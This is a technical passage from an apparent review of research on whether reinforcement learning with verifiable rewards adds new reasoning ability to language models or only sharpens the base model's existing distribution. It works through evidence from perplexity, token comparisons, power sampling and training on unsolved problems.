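The general drift is upward, so it can't explain the fall in perplexity on the gained problems. The fall is also the same for both authors, which makes it harder to explain as a change in how well ProRL predicts one style of writing. This is the best evidence in these perplexity studies that an RL model became better at predicting the solutions to problems its starting model couldn't solve.

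The evidence comes from very few problems. The paper's counts for ProRL-1.5B-v1 include only three gained problems on OlympiadBench, and on AIME24 only three lost problems and two that neither model solved. The perplexity table may use slightly different groups, since it has no entry for AIME25 gains although the counts include two. Still, one unusual problem could determine several of the averages.

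For a 1,000-token text, a drop in perplexity from 1.65 to 1.38 raises the log-probability by 179 nats, as much as if 13 tokens had each gone from a probability of one in a million to certainty. A single missing idea that ProRL learned is unlikely to explain a gain this large. It more likely comes from modest gains on many tokens, which could reflect greater familiarity with the type of mathematics or just with the way people and models write it up.

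Perplexities of 6 to 15 for Claude's reasoning on the never-solved problems are hard to attribute to difficult ideas. A perplexity of 8.76 means that the tokens have a geometric mean probability of only 0.11. If a few hard steps raised the perplexity of a 1,000-token text from 1.70 to 8.76, they would have to replace about 119 nearly certain tokens with tokens that each had a probability of one in a million. This suggests that the text was unlikely under the starting model throughout, perhaps because of its notation or format. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on problems in the same group had a perplexity of only 1.82.

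The same table also contains strong evidence that low perplexity does not imply reachability. On the gained OlympiadBench problems, which the starting model had failed to solve in thousands of attempts, it gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning a perplexity of 1.41. It gave Claude's reasoning a higher perplexity, 1.51, on OlympiadBench problems that the starting model did solve. The starting model's token entropy on its own responses to mathematics benchmarks averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.55 for text sampled at temperature 1. By the standard that Yue and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the gained problems would therefore count as likely responses from the starting model.

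### Style, length and predictability

Low perplexity under the base model might mean only that an RL model writes in a style the base model predicts well. JudgeRLVR, a paper on training reasoning models, treats perplexity as a measure of style. Style includes the layout of equations and the stock phrases between steps, which make up far more of a typical response than the few tokens that decide whether its method works. A response could therefore have low perplexity despite using a new idea, or high perplexity because it presents an old idea in an unfamiliar way.

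Before RL training, Qwen2.5-Math already solves some problems by writing program code and others in ordinary language. Nguyen and colleagues observed that on the Minerva benchmark, the share of code fell steadily during training until ordinary language dominated. Ordinary language had been more accurate on the training problems, but code had been more accurate on Minerva, so training pushed the model towards the worse method for that benchmark. If one style is easier to predict, a shift like this would change the average perplexity under the base model even if the responses in each style stayed the same.

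Length seems a less likely explanation for the result on MATH500. Karan and Du report that the base model's responses average 600 tokens and the GRPO model's average 671, a small difference compared with the change in likelihood. Other training runs changed length much more. *The Invisible Leash?* reports that ProRL shortened the average response from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens, while DAPO lengthened Qwen2.5-32B's from 1,426 to 4,989. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict, so length could distort a comparison of base perplexities in opposite directions for these two models. Length can't explain the changes in the reversed design, because both models score the same text.

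The most serious alternative explanation is that the responses are predictable text in general. Karan and Du also measured the base model's confidence, which is the negative of the average entropy of its next-token distribution. Confidence at a given position depends only on the preceding text, while likelihood also depends on the token that comes next. The GRPO responses had high confidence as well as high likelihood. So they included passages, such as routine algebra, where the base model gave most of the probability to a few tokens, and any ordinary continuation there would have a low perplexity.

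In a 2026 cross-scoring study, most open-weight models assigned higher perplexity to their own reasoning than to that of other models. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model would have written the text itself.

We can separate predictability from disagreement between the two models. At each position, the base model's expected surprise at the RL model's next token is

$$-\sum_v p_{\text{RL}}(v)\ln p_{\text{base}}(v) = H(p_{\text{RL}}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

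The first term on the right is the RL model's entropy, and the second is its KL divergence from the base model. Perplexity depends on the sum of the two, but only the second term measures how far the RL model has moved from the base model. If RLVR lowers the entropy, perplexity under the base model can fall even as the KL divergence grows.

Entropies reported by Yue and colleagues show how large this effect could be. On AMC23 at temperature 0.6, the base model's output entropy was about 0.47 nats per token and the RL model's was 0.22. If we score responses at the temperature used to sample them, the average RL response will have a lower base perplexity than the average base response as long as the RL model's KL divergence from the base model is below 0.25 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the limit is 250 nats. An RL model that always used a line of reasoning with a probability of $10^{-8}$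 under the base model could have a divergence as low as 18.4 nats, well below that limit.

Yue and colleagues would therefore have found much the same pattern if the RL model had moved that far or used such reasoning, though this doesn't show that it did. Their result does rule out some large changes. If RLVR had made the model write throughout in a way that was very unlikely under the base model, perplexity would have risen noticeably.

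RL training does not always make a model more certain of its next token. *The Invisible Leash?* reports that average token entropy fell in the AceReason and Skywork models but rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in ProRL and from 0.18 to 0.29 in the DAPO version of Qwen2.5-32B. By the equation above, responses sampled from ProRL at temperature 1 should have a perplexity of at least about 1.68 under its starting model, compared with about 1.55 for the starting model's own responses. These perplexities are approximate because the entropies come from responses sampled at temperature 0.6. ProRL's responses would then fall in the upper part of the starting model's perplexity range.

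The training method also affected perplexity in experiments on SAGE, which used 64 responses on two geometry problems. When training encouraged exploration, more of the responses had very high perplexities, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce responses with low base perplexity. But high perplexity is no more reliable than low perplexity as a test for new reasoning, since a response can also be improbable because it is oddly worded or wrong.

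## Evidence from token comparisons and altered decoding

Perplexity reduces a whole response to one number, which a few decisive tokens barely change. Researchers can instead compare the base model and the RL model at every token to find where training changed the next-token prediction. They can also change how the base model picks its tokens and measure how much of the RL model's accuracy it reaches without further training.

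### Comparing the two models at every token

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL models trained from it, one using DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO. Each RL model wrote 32 responses to every AIME problem. The RL model and the base model then both computed next-token probabilities at each position in those responses. Because the context was the same for both, any difference in the probabilities comes from training.

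To measure the difference at one position, they used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{RL}})$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Here are some invented cases with two candidate tokens:

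| Base model | RL model | JS divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.19 |
| nearly 1 and $10^{-8}$ | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.003 |

On AIME 2024, the divergence from the base model's predictions was near zero at more than 83% of token positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Predictions changed at many more positions when Meng and colleagues instead trained the same base model to imitate 42,000 examples of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

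An important change can produce a near-zero divergence. In the first row of the table, the RL model picks the likelier token 99% of the time instead of 95%. If a solution needs that token at 100 positions in a row, the chance of getting them all right rises from 0.6% to 37%. In the last row, a token becomes a million times more probable, but the divergence is only 0.003 because the token is still rare. A new move that the RL model makes once in a hundred opportunities would therefore barely raise the divergence.

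Meng and colleagues calculated most divergences after top-p truncation at 0.7, the setting they used for sampling. If both models give the same token a probability above 0.7, truncation leaves only that token and the divergence is exactly zero, even if one model gave it 0.75 and the other 0.99. They repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and found a similarly sparse pattern, so truncation doesn't explain the main result.

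At about 30% of positions where the divergence was above 0.1, the RL model's most probable token was also the base model's. It was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the RL model's most probable tokens under DAPO had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none did under SimpleRL.

RLVR mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Meng and colleagues add that the rare cases where it promotes improbable tokens may still matter for reasoning. DAPO's looser limit on probability increases seems to make these cases more common. In two DAPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one with a limit of 0.28 promoted improbable tokens more often than the one with a limit of 0.2.

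All these base probabilities are conditional on text the RL model wrote, so a token can have a base probability of 0.5 even after a paragraph that the base model would almost never have written.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions account for the accuracy gain by building responses from both models' tokens. In the forward experiment, the base model writes the response, but both models compute their probabilities at each step. Whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold, the RL model supplies the next token. The reverse experiment inserts base-model tokens into the RL model's response. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, and responses could have up to 8,000 tokens.

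They also varied the number of insertions allowed. Once a response reaches its limit, the model that started it finishes alone. The table shows roughly how many insertions per response it took to reach the other model's accuracy, leaving out those where both models chose the same token:

| Benchmark | Main writer | Inserted tokens from | Insertions per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before and after |
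| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% → above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% → below 4% |
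| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5% → above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32% → below 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, so the gain doesn't depend on one key token that all responses share. Even the first few insertions had a measurable effect, because every later token depends on them.

The forward experiment is good evidence that the base model can write most of a correct solution, since it wrote more than 90% of the tokens. Small improvements at those positions can't have been necessary for the gain, because the RL model influenced them only through the earlier text. Meng and colleagues conclude that the better reasoning paths "remain accessible to the base model". That is true in the sense that the base model can continue them when another model supplies the remaining tokens, but it doesn't establish that the base model would produce those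 tokens itself within a practical number of attempts.

A small share of tokens can also carry a lot of information. Thirty-eight tokens are perhaps 30 words, more than enough to explain the committee argument to someone who hasn't thought of it. The RL model chose each of its tokens based on all the preceding text, so it could redirect the solution whenever it started to go wrong.

The reverse experiment is harder to interpret because inserting base-model tokens might remove the RL model's good decisions, but might also confuse it with words in a style it no longer uses. On AIME 2025, the mixed responses scored slightly below the base model's, which hints that the mixing did some harm. Meng and colleagues note that the inserted tokens were mostly plausible and often meant the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced.

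### Power sampling

The swapping experiments need an RL model to choose the tokens. If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, we might get a similar gain by sharpening it directly. Karan and Du tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete response $y$ with probability

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability. They used $\alpha = 4$, so a response that was 10 times as probable as another becomes 10,000 times as probable. The formula uses no checker and no training data.

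Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ differs from power sampling because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose a model starts a response with A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with B, followed by one of three equally likely continuations. The A response has a probability of 0.4, and each B response has a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with A only 16% of the time, because B is the likelier first token. Under power sampling with $\alpha = 4$, it starts with A 84% of the time, because the most probable complete response starts with A. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, since a likely token can lead to many poor continuations.

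The example also reveals a bias. Suppose a line of reasoning has a total probability $P$ spread evenly over $N$ wordings. Its weight under the power distribution is then

$$N\left(\frac{P}{N}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{P^{\alpha}}{N^{\alpha-1}}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a line of reasoning that has ten times as many wordings as another, but the same $P$, gets a thousandth of the weight. Power sampling therefore favours reasoning with few, predictable wordings, but a reward for correct answers does not. Power sampling is also only one way of sharpening the distribution, so even if it clearly failed to match RLVR, that wouldn't prove that RLVR does something other than sharpen.

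Nobody can add up $p(y')^\alpha$ over all possible responses, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The sampler starts with a block of 192 tokens from the base model at a temperature of 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. It replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

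$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing one text from the other. The $q$ terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. After 10 such attempts, the sampler adds another block and repeats the process on the longer text. With unlimited attempts it would sample from $p_\alpha$ exactly, but with 10 it only approximates it. For responses of average length on MATH500, Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

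They compared it with GRPO models trained on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Base model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
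| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 86% of the GRPO gain for both models without training. More than half of the gain came from low temperature alone. In the pass@k comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling outperformed GRPO when both had more than one attempt, and it matched the base model when both had many. These results support the view that the base model could already readily produce correct solutions to most MATH500 problems.

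A third comparison, in which Karan and Du used the already instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is less informative because there was little RL gain to reproduce. GRPO barely improved the model on MATH500 (from 40.0% to 40.6%) and made it worse on HumanEval, where power sampling scored 73.2% and the GRPO version scored 13.4%.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) targets the same power distribution with a different sampler. The sampler writes several candidate responses in parallel, periodically copying those that fit the distribution better and dropping the others. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du's method scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the details of one algorithm.

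On HumanEval, however, Azizi and colleagues report 64.0% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, nearly twice the 32.9% that Karan and Du found. From this higher baseline, Karan and Du's sampler added 12 percentage points instead of 29. Differences in the prompt or in how the code was extracted could explain the gap between the baselines, so formatting may account for much of the original 29-point gain.

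### Power sampling on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL model they trained from it with GRPO, after removing training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. Ordinary samples used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and every method was limited to 8,192 tokens. With 16 samples per problem, the base model's accuracy was 10.00% and the RL model's was 19.32%.

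Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME:

| Base model | Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

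On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points for three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. With Qwen3-4B, it didn't widen the range of problems solved. Over eight runs, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408.

Different baselines partly explain the contrast with Karan and Du's 86%. Karan and Du measured the gain over sampling at temperature 1, while Zhang and colleagues used a baseline temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. The sampler may also have worked less well on long responses. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and 10 attempts per block but set a limit of 8,192 tokens, so each block had 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du say that larger blocks need more attempts.

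On AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% under ordinary sampling to 13.1% under power sampling, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. This fits the finding that loops can have very low perplexity, since a method that favors high-probability text will also favor loops. This sampler, at these settings, didn't reproduce the RL gain on hard problems, but exact samples from the power distribution might perform differently.

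Best-of-N is a simpler way to use extra computing power. It draws $N$ complete responses and keeps the one with the best score. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Talwar, Nemeth and Moss as evidence that best-of-N recovers most of power sampling's gains. If so, power sampling mainly finds solutions that already appear among a modest number of ordinary samples.

### One opening word and the choices after it

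Zhang and colleagues then ran their own token-swapping experiment with a simpler rule. At each step they compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If these differed, they used the RL model's token. Otherwise they sampled from the base model. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

In all 1,920 responses, the first token it supplied was "Alright". So they also forced the base model to start with that word and let it finish alone. As a control, they kept the opening and the same rule for finding disagreements, but used the base model's own top token at those positions:

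| Method | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Share of the RL gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The 90.5% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same rule recovered at least 86% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

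A gain of 35% from one word suggests that RLVR works partly by putting the model into a better mode of writing. But the base model's most probable first token was "Assistant" in 43% of responses, which suggests that it was continuing the chat template instead of answering. Forcing any sensible first word might have fixed some of this. The 35% figure is also rough, because adding "I" to the opening halved the gain, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

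In the control comparison, the RL model's later choices after the same opening added 5.2 percentage points (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6), while using the base model's top tokens where the two models disagreed added only 1.5. Always taking the base model's most likely token at these positions therefore doesn't produce the full gain, which depends on the specific tokens the RL model selects.

Most of these tokens look unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary changes of wording, 12% were changes to mathematical formatting and 2% were numbers. Opening and pause words such as "Wait" made up about 2%.

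One of those pause words helped solve a problem from AIME 2025. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. Adding them gives 118, but the pair (0, 0) belongs to both families, so the answer is 117. The base model can find the two families, but in 16 attempts it never checked whether they overlap. In one of the mixed responses, the base model's top token after "118" started a new section header, but the RL model's top token was "Wait". The response then checked for overlap, mostly in the base model's own tokens, and reached 117.

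The base model could evidently do the check but didn't start it. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 17%, so we can't tell from this example whether the model was unable to produce the correct path or would produce it only rarely.

Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" by a fixed rule, wherever the base model started a new header after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. But the RL model uses "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so whether the word helps depends on where it appears.

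In a separate analysis of responses written by the base model, Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the base and RLVR models' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence. The base model's entropy was higher at a marked position than at an unmarked one about 95% of the time. RLVR therefore made its largest changes mostly where the base model was already unsure, which makes these positions fairly easy to find. But finding them wasn't enough to improve the answers. Applying power sampling only where a classifier predicted a large difference gave an accuracy of 9.8%.

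### Where responses become more alike

RL models produce less varied responses than their base models, and much of the difference is in the opening. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings (the first 300 characters), while Zhang and colleagues' RL model produced only 3.2. The number of distinct final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

Counting openings probably exaggerates how much the reasoning narrowed, because the RL model usually starts with "Alright, I have this problem" and responses that share this introduction can still use different methods. The number of distinct answers isn't a good measure of distinct methods either, since most of the answers are wrong.

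The token comparisons also show larger changes near the start of a response, although changes occur throughout. In the mixed responses, the RL model supplied 6.0% of the tokens in the first tenth and a little over 3% in most of the second half. Meng and colleagues also found the highest average JS divergence at the beginning, and a smaller rise at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

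### More solved problems, at a higher cost

Borrowing only some of the RL model's tokens preserved more variety than using the RL model throughout. The mixed responses had 9.7 distinct openings per 16 attempts. They also solved more problems when Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts:

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
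| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Mixed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

Combining the two models within a response beat the RL model by 6.1 percentage points at 256 attempts, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It beat the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval just includes zero. Drawing whole responses from the RL model 92% of the time and from the base model otherwise scored 61.5%, so the advantage seems to come from combining the models within a response.

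These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but the mixed method runs both models for every token. The run with 256 attempts took about 1,012 GPU-hours. If running two models takes about twice as much compute as running one, a fairer comparison would give the base or RL model 512 attempts. Between 128 and 256 attempts, the base model's score rose by 9.1 points and the RL model's by 4.3. If each score rose by the same amount again between 256 and 512, the base model would pass the mixed method's 67.5% and the RL model would come within about two points of it.

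Lucky guesses may also play a part, because a method that produces more varied answers has more chances to hit the right one. Random guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts. The result does show that an RL model's token choices can help solve problems that the RL model itself rarely solves, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the mixture, or RLVR, creates paths that the base model lacks.

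### How plausible tokens can form an improbable path

Meng and colleagues found that RLVR mostly favours tokens the base model already considered plausible, which can make it seem obvious that the whole path was within reach. But the probabilities of successive choices multiply, as they do for the steps of a long solution. Each of Zhang and colleagues' mixed responses contains about 250 tokens from the RL model. They don't report the base probabilities of these tokens, so suppose each one had a probability of 0.2. The chance that the base model would make all 250 choices is

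$$0.2^{250} \approx 2 \times 10^{-175}$$

This number alone doesn't show that the path is out of reach, because any particular long text has a tiny probability. If 240 of the choices only affect the wording, the base model can make them differently and still follow the same reasoning. What matters is how many of them the reasoning depends on:

| Choices that must go the RL model's way | Chance in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts |
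| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 81% |
| 10 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.01% |
| 20 | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-11}$ |

If the base model makes each decisive choice a fifth of the time, a path with four such choices is reachable by the standard of 1,024 attempts, but a path with ten is not.

The rare tokens in Meng and colleagues' data allow a similar calculation. In their reverse experiments with DAPO, each response had about 260 positions where the divergence exceeded the threshold of 0.06 or 0.08. Suppose 200 of these had a divergence above 0.1, and at 5% of those 200 the RL model's top choice had a base probability below 0.01. A response would then contain about ten such tokens, and the chance that the base model would write all ten would be below $10^{-20}$. Four such tokens were enough for the committee argument. Again, this matters only if the tokens change the reasoning and no likelier wording would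 have the same effect.

The coverage results suggest that most of the choices aren't needed to get the right answer. The base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, nearly as many as the mixed method. If it makes each decisive choice with probability 0.2, a success rate of 1 in 256 allows for only three or four such choices. But the base model may have solved those problems by other paths or by luck, so its success doesn't show how likely it was to follow the RL model's reasoning.

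## Evidence from training experiments: problems solved only after reinforcement learning

Comparing two finished models doesn't show what the base model had learned before RLVR. Training experiments give researchers more control, because they can pick problems that a model keeps failing, train it, and retest it on the same problems. Some researchers also invent the tasks so that they know which skills the model had at the start.

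Some problems that seem newly solved will be ones that the untrained model failed only by chance. Sampling that model again would show how many.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives examples of training problems that a model seemed unable to solve. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks what he spent in total. The model correctly answered $574, but the key has $41, the cost of a single day. A model that matches this key after training has learned to give the wrong answer. In another problem, the key has 96 animals and the model wrote "64 32", for 64 weasels and 32 rabbits, without adding them. When researchers select problems that a model repeatedly fails, they also collect problems like these.

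### Long training on many kinds of task

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) made the best-known claim that RL expands what a model can solve. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, but they periodically replaced that copy with the current model, so the model could drift far from its starting point. Single-attempt accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on mathematics and about 55 on logic puzzles.

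They compared coverage with up to 256 attempts per problem. The RL model's coverage was the same as the starting model's or lower on some mathematics benchmarks, but it remained much higher on other tasks, including some where the starting model had never succeeded. One of these was the planning puzzle boxnet, which was not in the training data. However, the starting model solved about a third of the boxnet problems when *The Invisible Leash?* allowed far more attempts.

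Liu and colleagues also measured novelty, using an index of how much a response's wording overlaps with a large public text corpus. Responses overlapped less after longer training. This is weak evidence of new reasoning, because an old argument in unusual words would count as novel. The index also doesn't compare the responses with what the starting model would have written.

Critics of ProRL usually object that its starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This is a serious objection to the claim that RL can take a model beyond its pretraining, since the training may have brought out methods that the model had picked up from R1 but rarely used. It doesn't apply to the narrower claim that RL can take a model beyond its own starting point, because the distilled model is the right baseline for that. The weakness in that comparison is that the distilled model got too few attempts.

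Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MATH-Beyond* for this purpose. It consists of high-school competition problems that a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. A model whose training had only sharpened its starting distribution should solve hardly any of them. ProRL's model and another RL model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, both did poorly with 1,024 attempts. These two training runs evidently added little in this kind of mathematics, though another run might do better. The result is compatible with ProRL's gains on puzzles, because distillation had already trained the starting model extensively on mathematics.

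### Following unsolved problems through training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been distilled from a reasoning model, for 20 passes over the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The model solved 711 problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

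| The 265 problems unsolved at the start | After 2 passes | After 20 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 70 | 38 |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

By the end, the model had also lost 152 of the 711 problems it could solve before, so its coverage fell overall.

Chen and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the gains. Suppose a problem has no correct answers before training and $c$ correct answers afterwards. If its success probability hadn't changed, each correct answer could just as easily have turned up in the earlier batch. The chance that all of them fall in the later batch is

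$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. Most of the newly solved problems had only one correct answer, so the evidence of a real change is slight for any one of them.

The experiment included no fresh samples from the untrained model, but the model's pass@k scores allow a rough estimate of how many more problems such samples would have solved. Across the three benchmarks, the untrained model solved about 38 more problems with 256 attempts than with 128. If another 256 attempts added about as many, luck could account for all the gains that remained at the end of training and roughly half of those after two passes of training.

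This estimate is uncertain because Chen and colleagues seem to have scored answers in two ways. Their table of pass@k scores accepts a response if any boxed expression in it is correct. The untrained model failed on only about 211 of the problems by that rule, not 265. If the difference comes from a stricter rule in the tracking experiment, the model had boxed the right answer to some of the "unsolved" problems, but not where that rule required it.

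Luck is unlikely to explain a few of the gains. One problem had at least ten correct answers at the end of training. After 256 failures, the highest plausible success rate is 1.2%. At that rate, 256 new attempts would give three correct answers on average, and only about one in 1,000 sets of 256 attempts would give ten or more. Training almost certainly made that problem easier for the model, but this doesn't show that the model had no chance of solving it before.

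Chen and colleagues tested the model at six stages of training, and it solved 134 of the 265 problems in at least one test. Some of these successes could be luck, because each test gave the model more attempts. A problem with an unchanging success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in the first 256 attempts and a 78% chance of being solved at least once in the next 1,536 (six rounds of 256). The 68 problems that stayed solved in two consecutive tests are better evidence, as are the four that had seven or more correct answers in a single test.

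Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR does add abilities and that "overtraining" hides them. Training uses eight responses per problem, and they argue that if even one is right, the model could probably solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it still concentrates probability on a few solutions. Between the fifth and the twentieth training pass, average single-attempt accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

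A model may therefore have gained something even if its total coverage fell. Those gains still need their own evidence, which for most of them is one correct answer.

### Training only on failures

Training only on problems the model cannot yet solve might help if most updates are wasted on problems it can already solve. Chen and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight of its current responses were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they show, whereas updating only on problems with more correct responses tended to lower it.

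The group of problems with eight failures includes some with a success rate of a few percent, which the model would almost certainly solve within 256 attempts, so this result doesn't by itself show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The updates also contained no correct answers. GRPO can't learn from groups of answers that are all wrong, so Chen and colleagues used an algorithm that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 and makes it less probable. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 90%, other wrong answers 9.9% and the correct answer 0.1%. If training lowers the first to 50% and the others rise in proportion, the correct answer rises to 0.5%. The chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts then goes from 23% to 72%, even though no update included a correct solution. This would spread probability over answers that the base model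 already gave, which is the opposite of sharpening but doesn't require any new reasoning.

The final method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and leaves out those the model solves at least half the time. Its pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva, and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems. Ordinary GRPO fell below the base model on every benchmark where its pass@256 was reported. It is therefore much clearer that the method prevented losses than that it enabled the model to solve more problems, and each result comes from a single training run.

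*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that training on hard problems worked poorly. Problems were sorted by whether the starting model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts, and a model was trained on each group with GRPO. In one comparison, the model trained on the hardest group scored 65.0% on MATH-500 and 15.8% on Minerva, while a model trained on all the data scored 72.2% and 25.4%.

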